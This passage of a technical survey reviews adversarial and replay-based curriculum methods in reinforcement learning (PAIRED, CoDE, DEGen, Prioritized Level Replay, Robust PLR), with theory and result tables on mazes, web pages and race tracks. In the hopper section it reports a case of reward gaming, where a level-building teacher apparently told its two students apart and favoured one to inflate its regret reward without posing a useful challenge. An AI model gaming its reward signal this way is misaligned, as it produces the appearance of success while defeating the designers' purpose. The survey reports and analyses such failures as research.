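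NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Dennis and colleagues raised both problems. One saw little reason to expect the antagonist to be better than the protagonist, and so expected the regret estimates to be systematically wrong. Another asked how often the teacher and the antagonist would coordinate. Both reviewers raised their scores after the researchers replied, but no theorem settles either question. The theorems also don't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and the researchers note that learning with several agents may never converge.

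### The 2020 results

The main experiments used the 15 × 15 mazes. The PAIRED teacher began training with short paths and few blocks, then gradually lengthened the paths and added blocks, as the curriculum argument predicts. Dennis and colleagues then tested zero-shot transfer on six kinds of maze. Two only changed the number of scattered blocks. The others were Four Rooms, a larger version with sixteen rooms, a spiral called Labyrinth, and Maze, whose branching paths force the student to back out of dead ends.

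Students trained with PAIRED solved Labyrinth in 20 of 50 attempts (40%) and Maze in 9 of 50 (18%), while students trained on random levels scored 0% on both. The attempts aren't independent, because each group of ten comes from the same trained student, so one or two good training runs could account for much of the 18%. PAIRED also had a large lead in the sixteen rooms. All methods did well on the easiest tests, except that the minimax teacher's students did worse with fifty blocks.

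The growing mazes and the transfer scores came from different versions of PAIRED. The version with the best complexity results trained the students on the ordinary maze reward, while the one with the best transfer results trained them on regret and used a smaller teacher network. Both versions counted negative regret as 0. The paper therefore doesn't show that a single version produces both the longest mazes and the best transfer.

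In the hopper experiment, where a minimax teacher pushed the one-legged robot's reward to zero, the PAIRED teacher also lowered the reward but left the task solvable. It gets no reward for torques that no policy can overcome, because both students then get the same low score. When Dennis and colleagues later changed the robot's mass and friction, the PAIRED student performed better than one trained with a minimax teacher. But they tested only a minimax teacher whose limit rose to full strength. One with a well-chosen limit, like the one Pinto and colleagues used, would have been a harder test.

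The hopper teacher sees only the time step, and it applies the same torques to both students. An earlier attempt shows why these restrictions matter. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, reports that the PAIRED researchers first let the teacher adjust the forces on a robot's joints during an episode. The teacher appeared to tell the two students apart. It applied stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between them without providing a useful challenge, and training didn't work.

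The researchers never fully established how the teacher did this. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the students had begun to visit different states, so the teacher could tell from the robot's current state which student was in control. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the teacher could recognize. The difference between two returns estimates regret only if both students play the same level, which is guaranteed when the maze is finished before play begins but not when the level changes in response to the student.

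### Replacing the fixed antagonist

A fixed antagonist can get stuck. If it stops improving, the teacher can't earn reward for anything harder, and the levels stop developing. Dennis and colleagues tried two ways round this. In one, which they called Flexible PAIRED, two students play each level and whichever does better takes the antagonist's role. In the other, a whole population of students plays, along with several teachers that take turns building levels. The regret estimate for a population is

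regret ≈ (highest return in the population) − (mean return of the population)

Both alternatives did worse than ordinary PAIRED. The mazes that students solved were less complex, and transfer to the test mazes was weaker, although the students could still solve some of the hard mazes that agents trained with domain randomization could not.

Dennis and colleagues connect this to the second theorem. If the antagonist changes from level to level, the teacher and antagonist can't coordinate on levels that suit one particular student. That explanation is plausible, but the population version differed in other ways too. Each student played only one episode per level, so the regret estimate could no longer use the best of several antagonist attempts. With two students, the formula also reduces to half the absolute difference between their returns. The teacher then gets the same reward whichever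 student does better, so neither student is consistently the one that the levels are meant to challenge. The results support keeping a fixed antagonist in these mazes, but they don't isolate coordination as the reason.

### The dispute over the random baseline

The 2020 paper's comparison of PAIRED with domain randomization was uneven. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) reported in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the random baseline could place 25 blocks per maze, while the PAIRED teacher could place 50. Michael Dennis was a lead author of both papers.

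When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods 50 blocks, domain randomization did better than PAIRED. After about 500 million training steps, students trained on random mazes solved almost all the tests, including Labyrinth, where the 2020 baseline had scored 0%. Random mazes with 50 blocks evidently contain enough corridors and dead ends for a student to learn to navigate, even though long straight walls are still extremely rare in them.

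With 50 blocks, most of the tests had become too easy to tell the methods apart. The main comparison therefore gave every method 25 blocks. Jiang and colleagues trained each method ten times for 250 million steps and tested the students on eight kinds of maze, some of them new. These are the mean returns:

| Test maze | Domain randomization | PAIRED | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
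| Labyrinth, rotated | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Large corridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Maze, second version | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Perfect maze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sixteen rooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Sixteen rooms, second version | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

PAIRED matches or slightly beats domain randomization on both versions of Labyrinth and Maze, but most of the individual scores have a standard error of about 0.1, so these small leads mean little. Its lower average comes mainly from the large corridor, the perfect maze and the second set of sixteen rooms. The corridor and perfect-maze tests use a new random layout for each attempt, so a student can't do well on them by learning a route that happens to suit one maze.

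The re-test differed from the original in ways that could have affected PAIRED. The student saw a 7 × 7 patch instead of a 5 × 5 one, and the reward for a success fell all the way to 0 by the last step. The training run was also much shorter than in 2020, when PAIRED trained for 3 billion steps. Jiang and colleagues found that in longer runs PAIRED's mazes kept getting more complex, but slowly. The extra training time still doesn't justify the original comparison, because random mazes with 50 blocks produced students that solved nearly all the tests after 500 million steps, whereas PAIRED students still failed most attempts on Labyrinth and Maze after 3 billion.

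PAIRED also takes longer to run, because it trains three networks instead of only a student. It took about 160 hours to reach 250 million steps on the hardware that Jiang and colleagues used, compared with about 40 hours for domain randomization.

### What remains of the original claim

With equal numbers of blocks and twice as many training runs as in 2020, PAIRED students still outperformed minimax students, averaging 0.2 compared with 0.0. The regret argument's prediction is clearest for this comparison because the two teachers differ mainly in whether they are rewarded for an unsolvable maze.

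The training records from 2021 also show the expected back-and-forth. The antagonist kept earning higher returns than the protagonist. The teacher's reward fell as the protagonist adapted to the current mazes, and rose again when the teacher found a new kind of maze that widened the gap between the two students' returns. So the mechanism operated in mazes, but the levels it produced prepared students for unfamiliar mazes less well than random levels did.

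Later tests did not support the claim that PAIRED students transfer better than students trained on random levels. Jaques and Dennis described PAIRED as the only method that could occasionally solve Labyrinth and Maze, but students trained on random levels now solve Labyrinth regularly if the mazes have enough blocks. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods again with newer code and found that PAIRED performed about as well as domain randomization in standard mazes. The size of PAIRED's deficit therefore seems to depend on the implementation, but neither re-test found an overall advantage for PAIRED.

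Mead and colleagues trace part of the problem to the antagonist. It trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so an obstacle that is new to one is usually new to the other. If both fail, the estimated regret is 0, even when a competent policy would succeed and the true regret is large. The teacher can't distinguish such a level from an unsolvable one and has little incentive to build more like it. Example levels (b) and (c) are cases of this when the weak agent fills both roles.

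This weakness is in the estimate of regret, not its definition. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* also points to the difficulty of training the teacher, which has to make dozens of placements before it receives any reward, while both students keep changing. Later researchers have often kept the regret objective but pursued it by other methods. Jiang and colleagues got better results than either PAIRED or domain randomization by generating mazes at random and replaying those with high estimated regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) likewise trains its regret-based students on stored high-regret levels, without a learned teacher to build them.

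## How PAIRED fails on race tracks, in sparse mazes and on web pages

PAIRED guarantees a minimax regret policy only at equilibrium, which training may never reach. In experiments, training broke down when both students failed almost every level, when the protagonist fell so far behind the antagonist that very easy levels earned the teacher a high reward, and when the teacher settled on a narrow set of levels too early.

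### No signal when both students fail

PAIRED can get stuck in an equilibrium on an unsolvable maze when its two students are identical, or when they differ but neither can solve any maze. In the second case, both students score 0 whatever the teacher builds, and neither can learn to do better on an unsolvable maze. If the teacher built the short example maze (b) and the antagonist learned to finish it in 25 steps, the teacher's reward would rise from 0 to 0.91, but neither would gain by changing alone.

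Real students do slightly better than this, because even random moves sometimes lead to a nearby goal. So the more often an untrained teacher builds solvable mazes, the sooner it gets a useful reward.

Dennis and colleagues tried a tile-by-tile teacher, but its students solved only very short mazes. They suspected that the teacher built too many impossible mazes at first, though they do not report how many. If it did, the number of blocks is probably not the reason. An untrained teacher of this kind places about 42 blocks if it chooses equally often between placing the student, the goal, a block or nothing. The usual design ends up with about 43, because some of its 50 placements land on occupied tiles. The order of placement matters more. The tile-by-tile teacher works through the grid row by row, and if it places the student or the goal again, that object moves to the new tile. As a result,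 both end up in the bottom row about 95% of the time, on average four tiles apart. Two or three blocks can seal off a tile at the edge, so impossible mazes may well be more common. But the solvable mazes are also very short, which could partly explain the students' poor results. Either way, Dennis and colleagues sensibly advise designers to check that a teacher acting at random can build solvable levels.

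### Web pages that are too hard for both students

The teacher can also lose its signal when every level is solvable. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, trained students to fill in forms, book flights and shop on websites that a teacher assembles from 40 ready-made elements. Twenty-six are active, such as a text box for a first name, and each adds a piece of information the student has to enter. The other 14, such as page footers and product carousels, are passive and mostly distract the student. The teacher chooses a number of pages, then adds elements one at a time and can skip a turn. The student gets 1 for completing the task and −1 for failing, plus a fraction of a point for each field it fills in correctly and a small penalty for each step.

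Gur and colleagues give the example of a shop's home page with many elements but only one button that leads to the student's account. Two inexperienced students both click the wrong elements and get nearly the same low return. The difference between their returns is close to 0, which gives the teacher no indication that the page is too hard.

Knowing the true regret would not necessarily help, as Gur, Jaques and colleagues showed in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their example is a row of states in which the student has to move right N times to reach the goal. If it moves right with probability p at each step, it gets there without a single wrong move with probability p^N. For p = 1/2, this is about 3% for five steps and 0.1% for ten. If every task is solvable and every success is worth 1, the best possible return is always 1, so

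Regret(π, θ) = 1 − U(π, θ)

A teacher can raise this regret only by lowering the student's return, as a minimax teacher does, so it will make the row as long as it can. In the maze experiments, the speed bonus discouraged long levels because it made the best possible return lower on them than on shorter ones.

PAIRED's regret estimate fails differently on the same task. If neither student ever reaches the end of a ten-step row, the estimated regret is 0, the same as for a hundred-step row. The teacher therefore gets no signal to lengthen or shorten the row.

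### A difficulty budget for the teacher

Both papers add a second reward that depends on how much the teacher builds. In the 2022 method, called Compositional Design of Environments (CoDE), this reward is

difficulty reward = s × N / N_max

Here N is the number of elements on the site and N_max is the largest number allowed. The sign s is 1 if the better student's return is above a success threshold, −1 if it is below a failure threshold, and 0 in between. If both students fail, the teacher loses 0.5 on a site with half the maximum number of elements, but only 0.1 on a site with a tenth of the maximum. This gives the teacher a reason to build simpler sites, even though the estimated regret is 0 in both cases. Once a student starts to succeed, s becomes positive and the teacher gets more reward for larger sites.

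CoDE combines this with the regret estimate, using a weight α between 0 and 1:

teacher's reward = (1 − α) × regret + α × difficulty reward

The program adds up −log P(skip) over the teacher's turns instead of counting the elements, where P(skip) is the probability that the teacher gave to skipping. The sum is large when the teacher was unlikely to skip. The 2021 version multiplies the same sum by the better student's return, so it needs no thresholds.

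Both papers also drop the fixed antagonist and compare the better student with the average of the two. Dennis and colleagues had found that this flexible version did worse than a fixed antagonist in mazes, but on web pages it improved considerably while ordinary PAIRED failed to learn. Gur and colleagues attribute this to the flexible version's regret estimate, which is never negative and so gives a clearer signal of which sites are hard but possible. Neither set of experiments shows why the change helped on web pages and hurt in mazes. The flexible estimate is still 0 when both students fail equally badly, so it needed the budget as well.

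For the main comparison, Gur and colleagues trained CoDE with only two students, the same number as PAIRED, and averaged five training runs. They tested the students on sites that had not appeared in training:

| Test site | PAIRED, success rate | CoDE, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 20% | 92% |
| Address form | 8% | 98% |
| Payment form | 16% | 93% |
| Flight booking | 20% | 95% |
| Shopping | 6% | 95% |

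The CoDE researchers also built a grid world where students carry out chains of tasks, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and dropping a ball in a box. CoDE students solved 45% of the tests there, and PAIRED students solved 16%. Often no student earned any reward, so the regret was 0. Adding the difficulty reward improved the results significantly.

The difficulty reward accounts for much of the improvement on web pages too. Without the regret term, it was enough for easier tasks such as the payment form, but it did worse than full CoDE on more complicated ones. The difficulty reward keeps the size of the site in line with what the better student can do, while regret steers the teacher toward sites on which the two students differ.

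Like POET, CoDE still requires someone to choose its thresholds, and its results depend heavily on them. With both thresholds at −0.2 and α at 0.8, CoDE succeeded on 86% to 100% of attempts, depending on the site. With both thresholds at 0.2, it succeeded on only 10% to 57%, because the teacher added elements only when the students were already performing very strongly. The 10% was for flight booking, where PAIRED had reached 20%, so poorly chosen thresholds can eliminate CoDE's advantage over PAIRED.

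The budget also relies on the assumption that adding elements makes a task harder. This is roughly true of web forms, where each text box is another field to fill in, but not of mazes. Two blocks can make a maze impossible by enclosing the goal in a corner, while many blocks out of the student's way may make no difference. Gur and colleagues note that the budget is hard to apply when difficulty is not easy to calculate. In preliminary tests, they also found it unsuitable for tasks with an unreachable goal or no final goal. The budget therefore helps when a teacher's levels are solvable but too hard, but it does not replace regret as a defence against impossible levels.

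### The CarRacing generator and the Formula 1 tracks

In CarRacing, a driving game, the student earns points all the way round the track, so a lack of reward can't explain PAIRED's failure there. Jiang and colleagues adapted the game so that a teacher could design the tracks. The teacher picks twelve control points, one at a time, on a 10 × 10 grid, and the program draws a smooth closed curve from them, with fixed limits on how sharply it can bend.

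The student sees a small overhead image of the car and the nearby track, and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. The program divides the track into L pieces, gives the student 1,000/L points the first time it drives over each piece, and subtracts 0.1 points at every time step. A student that completes a lap quickly therefore scores a little under 1,000 points, and one that gets halfway round still scores about half that.

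To test zero-shot transfer, Jiang and colleagues built copies of twenty official Formula 1 circuits, including those in Monaco, Singapore, Italy and Germany. The twelve control points a teacher uses to build a track are too few to describe any of these circuits, so no teacher could have built one during training. They trained each method ten times, for 5 million steps per run, and gave every trained student ten attempts at each circuit.

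PAIRED students averaged 19 points, compared with 341 for students trained on random tracks. The scores listed for the individual circuits average 26, not 19, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison. On nine of the twenty circuits, PAIRED's average was below zero because the time penalty outweighed the points for distance covered. The students could not drive the game's original, simpler tracks either.

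Random tracks were a strong baseline here. Students earn points for every piece of track, so they can learn from circuits they never finish. Like the Formula 1 circuits, random tracks also contain some hairpin bends and stretches where two parts of the track run side by side.

### How the tracks became too simple

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* describes how PAIRED collapsed during training. The teacher first found tracks on which the antagonist did much better than the protagonist, and the protagonist never caught up. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler. By 5 million steps, the teacher was producing simple round tracks that the antagonist could drive easily and the protagonist still could not.

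The two students used the same learning algorithm and trained on the same tracks, so the initial difference between them was probably due to chance. The teacher then had an incentive to build more tracks that suited the antagonist. It only had to choose tracks on which the antagonist was already ahead. It did not have to treat the two students differently, as the teacher appeared to do in the early robot experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe.

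This could happen because the difference between two students is not the protagonist's regret. If the best possible return is added to and subtracted from the difference, it becomes

U(π_A, θ) − U(π_P, θ) = Regret(π_P, θ) − Regret(π_A, θ)

The measured gap is the protagonist's regret minus the antagonist's own regret. It therefore favours levels that the antagonist already handles well. These invented returns show how the two quantities can rank tracks differently:

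| Track | Best possible return | Antagonist | Protagonist | Measured gap | Protagonist's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 900 | 850 | 100 | 750 | 800 |
| Winding | 880 | 300 | 20 | 280 | 860 |

If the teacher's reward were the true regret, it would get slightly more reward for the winding track than for the round one. The measured gap gives it much more reward for the round track, because the antagonist has not learned to drive the winding track either. The gap can stay large on a track that any competent driver would find easy, as long as this protagonist drives it badly.

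The regret estimate does not fully explain the simple tracks, because the protagonist's true regret on the round track is also large. The antagonist solves the track easily, while the protagonist keeps failing it. According to the curriculum argument, the teacher should offer easy levels that the protagonist fails. This assumes that the protagonist will learn to solve them, forcing the teacher to find harder ones. In CarRacing, the protagonist did not learn, and the teacher kept earning a high reward for the same kind of track.

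Training had therefore not reached any equilibrium, even a bad one like the equilibrium on impossible mazes. The protagonist could have gained at any time by copying the antagonist's policy, but it never learned to do so. The researchers attribute this to poor exploration, because the protagonist had learned bad driving habits on its early tracks and did not try enough alternatives to unlearn them.

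### Entropy collapse and sparse mazes

In mazes, the teacher itself stopped exploring. Researchers measure how much a policy varies its choices by its entropy. If the policy chooses action a with probability p(a), its entropy is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

A maze teacher has an entropy of log 169, or about 5.1, if it picks among 169 tiles with equal probability, and 0 if it always picks the same tile.

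Training normally reduces entropy somewhat, because it makes successful choices more likely. But the maze teacher gets a single reward, after it has placed every object, and the training algorithm must infer from it which placements helped. If a maze happens to produce a large gap between the students, the teacher can become more likely to repeat placements that did not contribute to the gap. With 25 blocks, the student and the goal to place, this can happen to many placements. Once the teacher has almost stopped varying its choices, it is unlikely to find better ones.

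*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* reports this collapse in two maze settings. In one, the teacher always has 25 placements for blocks. In the other, it has a random number from 0 to 60, redrawn for each maze. In both, the teacher's entropy collapsed before training ended, and its mazes became sparser until many were nearly empty.

A narrow policy produces sparse mazes, perhaps because the teacher keeps choosing the same few tiles and wastes most of its blocks on tiles that are already occupied. The resulting mazes are trivial because both students solve them. In the 25-block setting, the protagonist and the antagonist earned nearly the same returns during training. The estimated regret was therefore small, but the teacher no longer explored enough to find mazes that would raise it.

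Nothing in the training objective for these runs counteracted the collapse. An entropy bonus, which rewards keeping choices varied, can be added, but Jiang and colleagues set it to 0 for both the teacher and the students in their 2021 mazes, and the 2023 experiments started from the same settings. In the original work, the version of PAIRED with the best transfer results used a bonus weight of 0.1. Jiang and colleagues tried weights only up to 0.01 for the teacher, with three training runs per setting. Their tuning may therefore explain part of PAIRED's poor results compared with random mazes in 2021.

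### An entropy bonus and copying the antagonist

The 2023 researchers tested two repairs. The first adds the entropy bonus to the objectives of the teacher and both students:

new objective = usual objective + c × H

The weight c sets how much variety counts compared with reward. For the teacher, c was 0.01 in mazes with 25 blocks, 0.05 in mazes with up to 60, and 0.1 in CarRacing. For the students, it was smaller, between 0.005 and 0.05.

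The second repair is behavioural cloning, which trains one policy to imitate another. PAIRED's teacher looks for levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the antagonist is a ready-made source of demonstrations. At regular intervals, the protagonist's training also reduces

D(π_A ‖ π_P) = Σ π_A(a) log(π_A(a) / π_P(a))

This quantity is 0 when the two policies give every action the same probability, and large when the protagonist rarely chooses an action the antagonist prefers. The program calculates it in states the protagonist has visited, so the protagonist learns what the antagonist would do there, for example after sliding off the road. Only the protagonist imitates in one-way cloning, while in two-way cloning the antagonist also imitates the protagonist.

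The researchers tested the maze students on twelve mazes, with five training runs per method, and the CarRacing students on the twenty Formula 1 circuits, with ten runs per method. These are the mean results:

| Method | Solved rate, trained with 25 blocks | Solved rate, trained with 0 to 60 blocks | Formula 1 return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 | 26 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.52 | 498 |
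| One-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.49 | 129 |
| Two-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.11 | 220 |
| One-way cloning and entropy bonus | 0.59 | 0.47 | 386 |
| Two-way cloning and entropy bonus | 0.39 | 0.45 | 641 |

The entropy bonus is the only repair that, on its own, helped substantially in all three settings. In CarRacing, it kept the teacher's tracks from becoming round, and their corners got sharper as training went on. In the mazes, the teacher kept building challenging layouts. But the teacher and the students received the bonus together, so these results don't show which of them needed it. The failure in CarRacing could have come from the teacher sticking to one kind of track, the protagonist sticking to one way of driving, or both.

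Cloning gave much less consistent results. With 25 blocks, students trained with cloning but without the bonus did slightly worse than those trained with ordinary PAIRED. This may be because the teacher builds nearly empty mazes, which give the antagonist no navigation skills worth copying. Cloning can also weaken the teacher's training, because it makes the two students more alike and so shrinks the performance gap the teacher learns from.

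When an entropy bonus kept the 25-block mazes varied, one-way cloning raised the solved rate from 0.45 to 0.59. Robust PLR, which trains the student only on levels replayed from a store, reached 0.64, but the difference between the two methods is within the uncertainty of five runs. Two-way cloning lowered the rate to 0.39. In CarRacing, however, two-way cloning with the bonus gave the best result, 641, compared with 531 for Robust PLR. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the students did best with no cloning. The researchers suggest that imitation helps when one student has fallen far behind, and can interfere when the two are about equally good.

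The repaired versions had an advantage because the researchers tuned them, while ordinary PAIRED kept its 2021 settings. They searched over several weights for the entropy bonus and for cloning, and the values they list for the mazes allow 240 combinations. They also chose settings using three of the twelve test mazes and three of the twenty circuits. This overlap had little effect, since without those levels the best 25-block method still averages 0.58 and the best CarRacing method 639.

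In a further test, the researchers replaced the learned teacher with a program that makes random edits to stored levels, but still scored each level by the gap between two students. With one-way cloning, this version solved 0.79 of the test attempts. Adding an entropy bonus reduced the rate to 0.61, although the same bonus had helped a lot when the teacher was a neural network. ACCEL, a replay method that also edits stored levels, scored 0.75 in this ten-run test but 0.61 on the same mazes in an earlier five-run test. The maze rankings are therefore uncertain, because differences of about 0.1 between methods may be due to chance variation between training runs.

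### Building the level while the student explores

An entropy bonus keeps the teacher's choices varied, but it doesn't make it easier to work out which placements were useful. In later experiments, Mead and colleagues found that learned teachers' levels still varied too little, even with high entropy bonuses. The problem is worse when interesting levels are rare, and they give the example of mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random layouts, the student can walk round the door and ignore the key, so neither affects the difficulty. The door blocks the way to the goal in only a few layouts.

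Their method, Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), relies on the student seeing only part of the maze at a time. The teacher fills in each area only when the student first sees it, then receives the part of its reward that comes from the student's next few steps. It therefore learns much sooner how a particular wall or door affected the student's performance. It also never places objects in areas the student won't visit, where they could only add noise. The levels also vary more, because the student's movements are partly random.

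A level that changes with the student's movements would be a problem for PAIRED, because its two students would no longer face the same maze. DEGen avoids this by having no antagonist and estimating regret from the student's value estimates. With a new regret estimate that Mead and colleagues designed, DEGen matched or beat replay methods in small mazes and did substantially better in larger ones, where random generation seldom produces useful levels. Performance was poor when they trained learned teachers directly on the regret estimates that replay methods commonly use, so letting the teacher build the maze step by step explains only part of the improvement.

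## Prioritized Level Replay and the choice of existing levels

Many of PAIRED's failures come from having to train a network to build levels. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) instead uses a random generator, as domain randomization does, and its teacher only chooses which existing levels the student replays. The generator receives no reward, so it can't learn to wall off goals or settle on round race tracks that suit one student.

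The random generator in Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) produces some unsolvable and trivial levels by chance. PLR therefore scores each level by how much the student could learn from playing it again, and rarely replays those with low scores. Among thousands of random levels, some will get scores that are too high, but the generator won't start making more of them in response, whereas a learned teacher would.

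Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, developed the method for games and mazes that a program generates from a numerical seed. The teacher must be able to load the same level again, but it doesn't need to know what the level contains or how hard it is. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) compares PLR with prioritized experience replay, an older technique that retrains a network on stored records of past episodes. PLR stores the level instead, and the student plays it again with its current policy.

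### How PLR picks a level

Every episode follows the same steps:

1. With probability p, the program picks a level from the replay buffer, its store of past levels. Otherwise the generator makes a new one.
2. The student plays the level, and the training algorithm updates its policy.
3. The program calculates a score from that episode and notes when the student played the level.
4. A new level goes into the buffer if there is room. If the buffer is full, the program finds the stored level with the lowest chance of replay and replaces it if the new level has a higher score.

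The original score is the average absolute difference between the student's value estimates and the returns it got. If the student always solves or always fails a level, its estimates should soon become accurate and the difference should shrink. The difference stays large on levels the student solves only some of the time. Later versions replace this score with estimates of regret.

Scores go out of date as the student improves, so the chance of replay also depends on staleness, the number of episodes since the student last played the level:

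P_replay = (1 − ρ) × P_S + ρ × P_C

P_S depends on the scores and P_C on staleness, and ρ sets the balance between them. With rank prioritization, the level with the highest score has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. For level i,

P_S(i) = (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^(1/β)

P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

The temperature β controls how strongly the teacher favours top-ranked levels. The current episode number is c, and C_i is the episode in which the student last played level i.

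Suppose the buffer holds three mazes, and β and ρ are both 0.3. A maze's weight is then its rank raised to the power −3.33:

| Maze | Score | Weight | P_S | Episodes since last played | P_C | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.89 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.099 | 0.09 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.02 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Only the order of the scores matters here, so the result would be the same if the second maze scored 0.49. Even in a buffer of 4,000 mazes, the first maze would still have a P_S of about 0.87. The teacher doesn't keep replaying this maze indefinitely, because each replay updates its score. As the student masters the maze, its score falls and another maze moves up.

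Although the third maze has a low score, its staleness makes it more likely to be replayed than the second. It might have been far too hard 60 episodes ago but be within the student's reach now. Staleness also makes old levels less likely to be removed, since the program discards the level with the lowest overall chance of replay, which is not always the one with the lowest score.

In the original experiments, the training set was finite and the replay probability rose as the student played more of the levels. With 200 levels, the probability was 25% after the student had played 50 of them and 100% after it had played them all. Versions for unlimited random levels use a fixed probability. In the 2021 maze experiments, Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.5, with a buffer of 4,000 levels and the same temperature β and staleness weight ρ as in the example. In 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues kept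 those three settings for their four-legged robots but raised the replay probability to 0.8.

### The first results on video games

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel tested PLR on Procgen, a benchmark of sixteen video games with generated levels. For each game, students trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then played levels they had never seen. The comparison method, uniform sampling, picked every training level with equal probability. Ten training runs per game gave these average returns on unseen levels, relative to uniform sampling:

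| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 100% |
| PLR | 128% |
| UCB-DrAC, which alters the images the student trains on | 130% |
| UCB-DrAC with PLR | 176% |

PLR did significantly better than uniform sampling on ten of the sixteen games. The average gain depends heavily on one of them, BigFish, where the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9. Across the other fifteen games, the average gain is about 17%. In Procgen's own maze game, PLR and uniform sampling both scored 5.5. Dodgeball also inflates the combined method's 176%, because the method's return there was six times that of uniform sampling. Without Dodgeball, the average is about 147%.

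The gains appeared only when the teacher used both scores and staleness. PLR improved on uniform sampling by 35% on the benchmark's hard setting, so the advantage wasn't limited to easy levels.

A separate test used grid mazes with about 4 billion possible levels. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel gave PLR only 6,000 of them, yet its students did better on unseen mazes than students trained on levels sampled uniformly from the full set. For roughly the first 4,000 policy updates, PLR found no useful order for the mazes. It then gradually shifted toward harder ones, although it had no information about their difficulty. The result comes from three training runs, but it shows that which levels a student trains on can matter more than how many are available.

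### Robust PLR and its guarantee

In the original method, the student learns from every level it plays, including new random ones. With a replay probability of 0.5 and an unlimited supply of levels, half of its training is still domain randomization, which includes unsolvable and trivial levels. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues proposed Robust PLR, in which the student plays new levels only so that the program can score them, and learns only from replayed ones. At the same replay probability, this ignores half of the available experience, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is counterintuitive.

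They arrived at the idea by treating PLR as a game with two teachers, a framework they call dual curriculum design. The first teacher, the curator, replays the levels on which the student has the most regret. The second generates levels at random. Let p be the share of the student's training that comes from the curator, B⁻ and B⁺ the lowest and highest possible returns, and R* the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. At a Nash equilibrium,

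student's worst-case regret ≤ R* + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

The published formula reverses the inequality, which would make it true of any policy, but the proof and the surrounding text support this version. The paper also sometimes uses p for the probability of a new level.

A short argument shows why the guarantee improves with more replay. Let M be the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium. The curator chooses levels where the regret is M, and regret on random levels is never negative, so the student's average regret in training is at least pM. A minimax regret policy would average at most R* on the same levels. The student's policy is already the best response to those levels, so its average can't be higher than that, which gives pM ≤ R*. It follows that

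M − R* ≤ (1 − p)M ≤ (1 − p)(B⁺ − B⁻)

This is half the excess regret that the published bound allows. Maze returns lie between 0 and 1, so regret in a maze can't exceed 1. At p = 0.5, the published bound allows an excess of 1, which adds no constraint, while the tighter bound allows an excess of 0.5. Robust PLR trains only on replayed levels, so p is 1 and the excess is 0.

Jiang and colleagues also constructed a case in which training on random levels does pull the student away from the minimax regret policy. In this version with numbers filled in, there are two special levels and a very large number of ordinary ones:

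| Policy | Return on special level 1 | Return on special level 2 | Return on each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Compromise 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The best worst-case regret is 0.5, which a student achieves by choosing between the two specialists at random. Suppose half its training levels come from the curator and half are random. The curator picks the two special levels equally often, and the random levels are almost always ordinary. Either specialist then averages 0.25 and either compromise averages 0.30, so the student learns to switch between the compromises. It then averages 0.3 on a special level, where the best policy gets 1, so its worst-case regret rises to 0.7. If the student learns only from replayed levels, the specialists average 0.5 and the compromises 0.3, so it returns to the specialists.

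Like PAIRED's guarantee, Robust PLR's describes an equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues state that nothing guarantees training will reach one. It also assumes that the curator can find the level with the highest true regret among all possible levels. In practice, the curator chooses from a few thousand levels, ranks them by estimated regret, and replays some because their scores are out of date. The theory is a good reason to try Robust PLR, but experiments have to show that it works.

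### REPAIRED

Robust PLR can also work with a learned generator. Jiang and colleagues combined it with PAIRED as Replay-Enhanced PAIRED (REPAIRED). The PAIRED teacher replaces the random generator, and the protagonist and antagonist each have their own replay buffer.

When a new level is needed, the teacher builds one and both students play it without learning from it. The teacher learns from the difference between their returns, and their episodes also determine the level's score in each buffer. In a replay, each student learns from a level in its own buffer, so the two may train on different levels. If all three networks and the two curators reached an equilibrium, the protagonist would have a minimax regret policy whatever the replay probability, because the teacher and the curators all maximize regret.

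### Results on mazes and Formula 1 tracks

Jiang and colleagues included the replay methods in the same experiments that compared PAIRED with domain randomization, on 25-block mazes and Formula 1 circuits. These are the mean returns:

| Method | Test mazes | Formula 1 circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

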